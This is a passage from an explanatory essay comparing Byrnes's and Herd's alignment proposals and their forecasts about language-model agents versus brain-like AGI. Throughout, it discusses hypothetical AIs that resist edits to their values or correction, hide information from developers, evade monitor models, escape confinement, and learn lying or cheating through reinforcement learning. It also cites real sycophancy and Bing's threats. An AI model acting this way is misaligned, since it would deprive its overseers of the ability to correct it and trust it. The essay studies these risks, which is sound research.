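The video method could pick out the wrong concept, because the neurons that respond might represent a person saying "human flourishing" rather than flourishing itself. Byrnes relies on the checks in the third step to catch this. Herd accepts that the checks will be imperfect, but expects developers to get several attempts if the AI is still below human level and they keep it confined.

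An experiment by Anthropic in 2024 showed that researchers can find a concept in a large network and make it dominate behaviour, which is part of what the plan requires. The researchers amplified the activity in the language model Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude then brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question, and even said that it was the bridge. But the plan needs an AI that makes plans on behalf of its concept, which takes more than being preoccupied with it. Herd has a similar reservation about such methods, since they do not select a goal in a part of the system that represents goals. When a commenter put the methods' usual success rate in unfamiliar situations at about 70 percent, he agreed that nobody could yet carry out the procedure safely.

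Developers also have to pause training at the right moment. Byrnes hopes that the AI will understand flourishing long before it is willing and able to undermine its developers. Confining the AI could help, as might a first stage in which it only learns to predict and takes no actions. Herd is more confident, arguing that deep networks learn fairly predictably, at least until they start directing their own learning. Developers should therefore be able to stop at what he calls "para-human level", where the AI knows a good deal about people but can't yet escape.

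Herd needs stronger evidence than predictable progress, because developers also have to know when the AI could start hiding things from them. Byrnes wrote in 2026 that developers now handle a misbehaving agent by switching it off, changing the reward or the training, and trying again. He expects this to work well until an AI can plan around it, and then to fail suddenly. Such an AI would try to prevent developers from editing its values.

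### When the concept breaks apart

Even the right concept is a loose set of associations, and these may conflict in situations the AI has never met. In the 2025 essay on sculpting, Byrnes gives the example of an AI that wants to be helpful and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so would fit some associations of helpfulness and go against others. New technology could produce much stranger cases. The AI might then form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that it didn't care about. In the fourteenth post of his series, Byrnes imagines an AI that stops human society from ever changing, or replaces people with an endless video game about them, because that is the closest match it can find to its idea of flourishing.

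He thinks people underestimate this danger because of how they use such words themselves. When people ask whether a strange future would count as flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and notice whether it seems good. The concept seems to apply easily to new cases because they are consulting their own moral reactions. An AI without human-like instincts would have the concept's associations but lack those reactions.

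In his January 2024 essay, Herd replies that concepts learned through language should generalise fairly well, because each word gets its meaning from many others. He concedes that meanings still shift as a person or a network learns, and gives this as a reason to keep the AI under human control.

Experience with language models gives Herd's view some support. One commenter on the sculpting essay observed that Claude already reasons sensibly about unfamiliar moral questions, and another that Claude might judge possible futures more as Byrnes does than most people would. Byrnes told the first commenter that his own thinking about this part of the argument might have been "kinda wrong". But he had already pointed out in a footnote that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so questions that sound strange may be familiar to a language model. A truly new situation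 would be more like an ancient Egyptian seeing the present day.

### Whether the goal would last

Alignment stability is the question of whether an AI keeps its goals as it continues to learn and reflect. Herd said in his 2023 essay that these plans mainly provide "an initial loose alignment", and left open whether it would last. He took some comfort from alignment researcher Alex Turner's argument that an AI with a single dominant goal will act to protect it. But he noted that the argument does not cover an AI with several goals, or one whose goal is spread across a network.

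Byrnes similarly argues that an AI that cared about the distant future would usually resist changes to its desires, for the same reason that a man leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is: taking it would ruin the campaign. This resistance would help if the edit to the AI's goals had succeeded, but it would also preserve a mistake. The outcome might depend on which desires the AI happened to acquire first, which makes it harder to predict.

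Byrnes's view of learning is another reason to doubt the plan. He compares developers to parents, whose influence fades once their children live in a distant city. On this view, a brain-like AGI that keeps learning will settle into whatever suits its reward function and the real world, however it began. The plan therefore has to restrict later changes to the AI's desires. But the AI must still learn about the world, and as its concepts change, a fixed valence may end up attached to something its developers never intended.

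Byrnes said in 2025 that he had become more pessimistic about the plan since proposing it. In the January 2026 revision of his series, he was mildly sceptical but still thought it might turn out all right. Herd sent him critical comments on drafts of the sculpting essay. Herd's published answer to the problem is to keep the AI correctable, so that people can repair its goals when they drift. But the AI's willingness to keep accepting correction would rest on a learned concept that could also drift.

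## Whether language model agents or brain-like systems come first

Herd's preferred goal, an instruction in plain words, suits an AI that already works in language, while the plan to edit a critic requires an AI that has a critic. The plan developers use will therefore depend on which kind of AGI they build first. Herd and Byrnes disagree more about which kind that will be than about the brain.

### Herd's case for agents

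Herd set out his case in April 2023, in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*. The best-known agent at the time was AutoGPT, a script that repeatedly called a language model to work towards a goal its user typed in. A cognitive architecture is a model of the mind built from separate parts, such as memory and perception, that work together. Herd proposed putting a language model at the centre of one to choose each next step.

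His first premise is that the language model already supplies most of the knowledge. He compared GPT-4 to the fast, automatic side of human thinking and judged it better than the human version, but it lacked the ability to stop and think. A person in front of a rickety bridge can take a long time to imagine the crossing, remember other bridges or look for more information, whereas a language model on its own had to decide in one pass and had no way to detect that the decision needed more care.

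The second premise is that developers can add two missing abilities with little effort. One is episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences. An agent can save what happened as text and later search for passages that match its present situation. The other is executive function, the mind's control over its own thinking. Before developers added it, the human user provided this control by writing a prompt, judging the answer and trying again. A script can do the same by prompting the model to list subgoals, work on the first, and judge whether it succeeded.

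Herd expected these additions to strengthen one another. If an agent failed to order a hairbrush, an extra call to the model could identify whether the problem was finding the brush or placing the order, and the agent could then search its memory for relevant precedents. None of this requires training a large model, so individuals and small firms could contribute.

The third premise is that the resulting agent pursues explicit goals, starting with the one its user writes. In September 2023 Herd gave such agents a 50 percent chance of being the first route to AGI, which he called a "round no-idea" figure. He considered loosely brain-like reinforcement learning agents a highly plausible alternative.

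The second premise has fared worst. AutoGPT often got stuck in loops or wandered off its task. This reminded Herd of people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, and he expected the fixes to be simple. In *My research agenda and work* (June 2026), he says he was largely wrong about speed and ordering, because agents of this kind did not quickly become useful. He says he was right that the industry would invest heavily in step-by-step reasoning. Memory and planning aids, such as the notes and task lists that coding agents keep, have only recently begun to help.

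### Byrnes's case for a plateau

Byrnes expects that language models will never reach AGI, whatever tools and training developers add. His test in *Foom & Doom 1* is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. People do this on their own, but Byrnes thinks language models will always need people to assign them tasks and keep the project on course.

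Byrnes's main reason is that language models get their abilities by imitating human text. Imitation produces impressive abilities quickly, but he expects it to level off near the limits of what people already know. He contrasts language models with children who grow up without a grammatical language and invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. He argues that a language model trained on text without grammar would not produce it. He takes the human cortex as proof that a learning algorithm with this power exists, and expects researchers to find it eventually.

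To explain why nobody has found the new algorithm yet, Byrnes pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted proof despite a million-dollar prize. A proof was found with AI in November 2026. The example still shows that a sought-after idea can take a very long time to find, but the proof also gives some reason to doubt his prediction that language models will be no more than a helpful tool in the search for the algorithm.

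Byrnes expects fast progress once someone has the algorithm. He guesses that one consumer graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less, and at most about two calendar years.

One commenter objected that weaker versions of the new algorithm would come first, need large computer clusters, and work in combination with language models, so the change would be more gradual. Byrnes replied that imitation would get in the way. If Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she learns more by asking what he means than by repeating it. The commenter answered that developers only need some way to benefit from human data, whether or not a brain would use it that way. This seems right, because Byrnes's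 reply counts against one crude way of combining the two methods, and developers could try many others.

Byrnes also says that he is not arguing in that essay for his belief that language models will fall short. The argument from imitation makes a plateau plausible, but it doesn't show how high the plateau would be.

### Counting what imitation contributes

*Foom & Doom 2*, also from June 2025, makes the argument most fully. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its predictions then serve as its output, so it writes what it has observed people writing. In humans, observing a behavior doesn't directly produce it. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns what skateboarding looks like, but takes it up only if they want to, perhaps because they admire the skateboarder.

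Byrnes illustrates the contribution of each stage with invented chances that a model will produce a correct answer to a difficult proof. The gain at each stage can be measured in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance:

bits = log₂(new chance ÷ old chance)

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining on text | 0.1% | 156.1 |
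| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, which is about 156 bits (47 × 3.32), or 95 percent of the total of about 164 bits. Byrnes estimates that 99 percent of a language model's competence comes from imitation, but both percentages are based on guesses.

The calculation shows that reinforcement learning starts from a model already close to the answer, but reinforcement learning may still matter a lot. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 30 percent cuts the average number of attempts from 1,000 to between three and four, which may determine whether the system is usable. The share also depends on the first number in the table. A longer proof is harder to find by chance, so it adds to pretraining's bits even if the later stages do the same work.

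Byrnes returned to the subject in 2026, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, with a new invented example in which imitation supplies 322 bits and reinforcement learning supplies 10. He also cites experiments by Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that a model without the last stage of training, if given about a thousand tries, could generally solve the same problems as a model with it. Liu and colleagues (2025), however, reported problems that a model without that stage never solved.

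In a comment, Byrnes suggests how both could be true. Suppose a solution takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10 percent of the time will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If training raises that rate to 95 percent, the model will succeed 36 percent of the time without having learned any new step. He warns that all these experiments used older, openly available models.

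A commenter raised a more serious difficulty for conclusions about safety, which is that a model's goals and habits of reasoning might take up very few bits and still matter more than all the facts it has learned. Byrnes broadly agreed, but added that goals also come partly from pretraining. For example, a model that has learned to continue "I'm cold" with putting on a coat will act on that pattern once it has tools.

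### What the order changes for safety

Byrnes attributes much of the good behaviour of today's models to imitation. When people in written text act kindly, they usually don't turn on each other as soon as circumstances change, and a model that imitates them inherits this tendency. Training on feedback then selects for pleasant behaviour, though it cannot distinguish lasting kindness from pretence. Reinforcement learning for success at tasks selects for whatever works, which can include lying and cheating, so Byrnes expects it to weaken the kindness learned from imitation. He thinks even the failures of imitation, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening users in 2023, resemble human craziness rather than the ruthless pursuit of a score.

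Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI would not become kind by imitating people. If it watched a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream, it would learn that people who queue get ice cream, and perhaps what Ahmed wants and believes, but this would not make it want to wait its turn or care whether Ahmed was sad. Those desires would have to come from its reward function. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes adds that a superintelligence would differ systematically from today's language models even if it came out of research on them. On his view, then, Claude's good behaviour is weak evidence about how later systems will behave.

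Herd thinks language model agents would be the easiest plausible kind of AGI to align. Developers can include safety in the agent's list of goals, read its reasoning in English, and have a separate copy of the model review each plan before the agent acts on it. Much of this work would also make the agents more useful, because keeping an agent to a practical goal poses most of the same problems as keeping it to an ethical one.

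Herd acknowledges that a model may hide information in its text, that a capable agent would write far more than people could read, and that a very intelligent model could probably evade the reviewer. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay noted that even readable reasoning can be incomplete, or may not be what produced the answer. Stating a goal in words also doesn't stop its meaning from drifting as the agent learns. Herd suggested adding the goal of keeping its goals stable, but pointed out in a footnote that this could lead the agent to resist correction.

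The order also affects how much time and practice people get. If agents come first, developers will face the hard problems in systems that resemble those they already study. In Byrnes's scenario, much of that experience would not carry over, and tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train the new kind of AI. He also doubts that AI could do much of the alignment research. He thinks that by the time brain-like systems were good enough to help, they would find it easier to invent superintelligence than to make it safe.

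### Reinforcement learning on top of a language model

The two kinds of AI may be combined. Herd noted in 2023 that researchers often propose using reinforcement learning to train an "outer loop" that would control what a language model agent thinks about next. Developers could then state the agent's goals in words and also edit the values in its critic. But the critic would have to keep scoring options while the agent worked, because editing a critic used only for training would have no effect once training was over.

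Byrnes accepts that companies already combine the two methods, and he describes this as trading some good behaviour for competence. Removing bugs that let models succeed by cheating should reduce the loss of good behaviour, but he doesn't know whether anything could eliminate it. He would worry more about language models if reinforcement learning supplied much more of what they can do. Herd has come to a similar view, writing in 2026 that much of Byrnes's analysis also applies to language models that undergo more reinforcement learning and direct their own learning. For such a system, the reward function would matter again, and a well-written goal might have to compete with it.

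### How Herd's view has moved

Herd now gives a 50 to 90 percent chance that the first AI capable of taking control from people will be a language model with added abilities. This event differs slightly from the one he considered in 2023. He chose the new threshold because developers use "AGI" for many weaker systems. He also calls it "pretty plausible" that a more brain-like AI will overtake language models, as Byrnes predicts. Byrnes thanks him for critical comments on a draft of the essay that makes this prediction.

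Herd's essays since 2025 are less reassuring about agents than his early ones. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (September 2025), he imagines "SuperClaude", a very helpful agent that thinks at length while working on complicated tasks. It could start thinking about its own goals and reach conclusions far from anything in its training. It also has a limited long-term memory, so a conclusion it reaches once can affect what it does later. Herd considers these conclusions very hard to predict. He had recommended thinking and memory as ways to make language models capable, and they are now also his main reason to doubt that the models' good behaviour will last.

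Herd's February 2026 essay, *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, concerns metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, which helps people notice when they are unsure or have made a mistake. Language models seem to lack much of this ability. They agree too readily with their users and produce convincing but wrong work, and Herd worries that people will rely on such work to solve alignment. He thinks the danger may be greatest if Byrnes is right about which kind of system comes first, since people might then trust a language model's faulty plan for a brain-like successor. Better metacognition would reduce this risk but also make the models more capable.

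Herd has also changed his mind about what to aim for. An AI that follows instructions gives its power to whoever instructs it, and he came to fear that many people with such AIs could be almost as dangerous as a misaligned AI. He therefore shifted back towards hoping for an AI with good values of its own, although he still weakly believes that following instructions is the easier target.

### What the evidence of 2026 tests

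In November 2026 the evaluator METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and METR estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

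This result supports Herd's expectation that systems built on language models would learn to carry out long tasks in pursuit of a goal. It gives less support to his original idea of how they would do it, because it doesn't separate the effect of added memory and control scripts from the effect of better-trained models.

For Byrnes, the result means the plateau has not yet appeared in this kind of work, but it does not contradict his account of where the abilities come from. METR's tasks are largely in software, where models have plenty of human examples to imitate and can check their results automatically. Byrnes expects language models to do best when they have both. His 20-step example also shows how small improvements at each step can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which fits his account less well.

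The result mostly leaves open the question Byrnes cares about most, which is whether a language model can go on learning new things after its training ends. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd argues that developers will add this ability. A commenter there explains that a model's weights are frozen after training, so it can then learn only from the text in its context window. Byrnes compares learning after training to that of a teenager who starts on number theory and years later is an expert in its most advanced parts, with notes her younger self couldn't read. He says that recent proofs by language models are different, because mathematicians can follow them with concepts they already have.

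A 27-hour task is too short to show whether a model could do what she did. If the horizon kept doubling at the same rate, it would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the autumn of 2028. People who spend a year on a project usually have to learn a lot along the way, so success on tasks that long would be much stronger evidence against Byrnes.

Even then, Byrnes's forecast might be hard to refute. He said in 2025 that the question would probably be settled quite soon, but in 2026 he admitted that he finds it tricky to predict what language models will do from the limit he has in mind. He is confident that they will not invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, and he leans towards thinking that they could not wipe out humanity.
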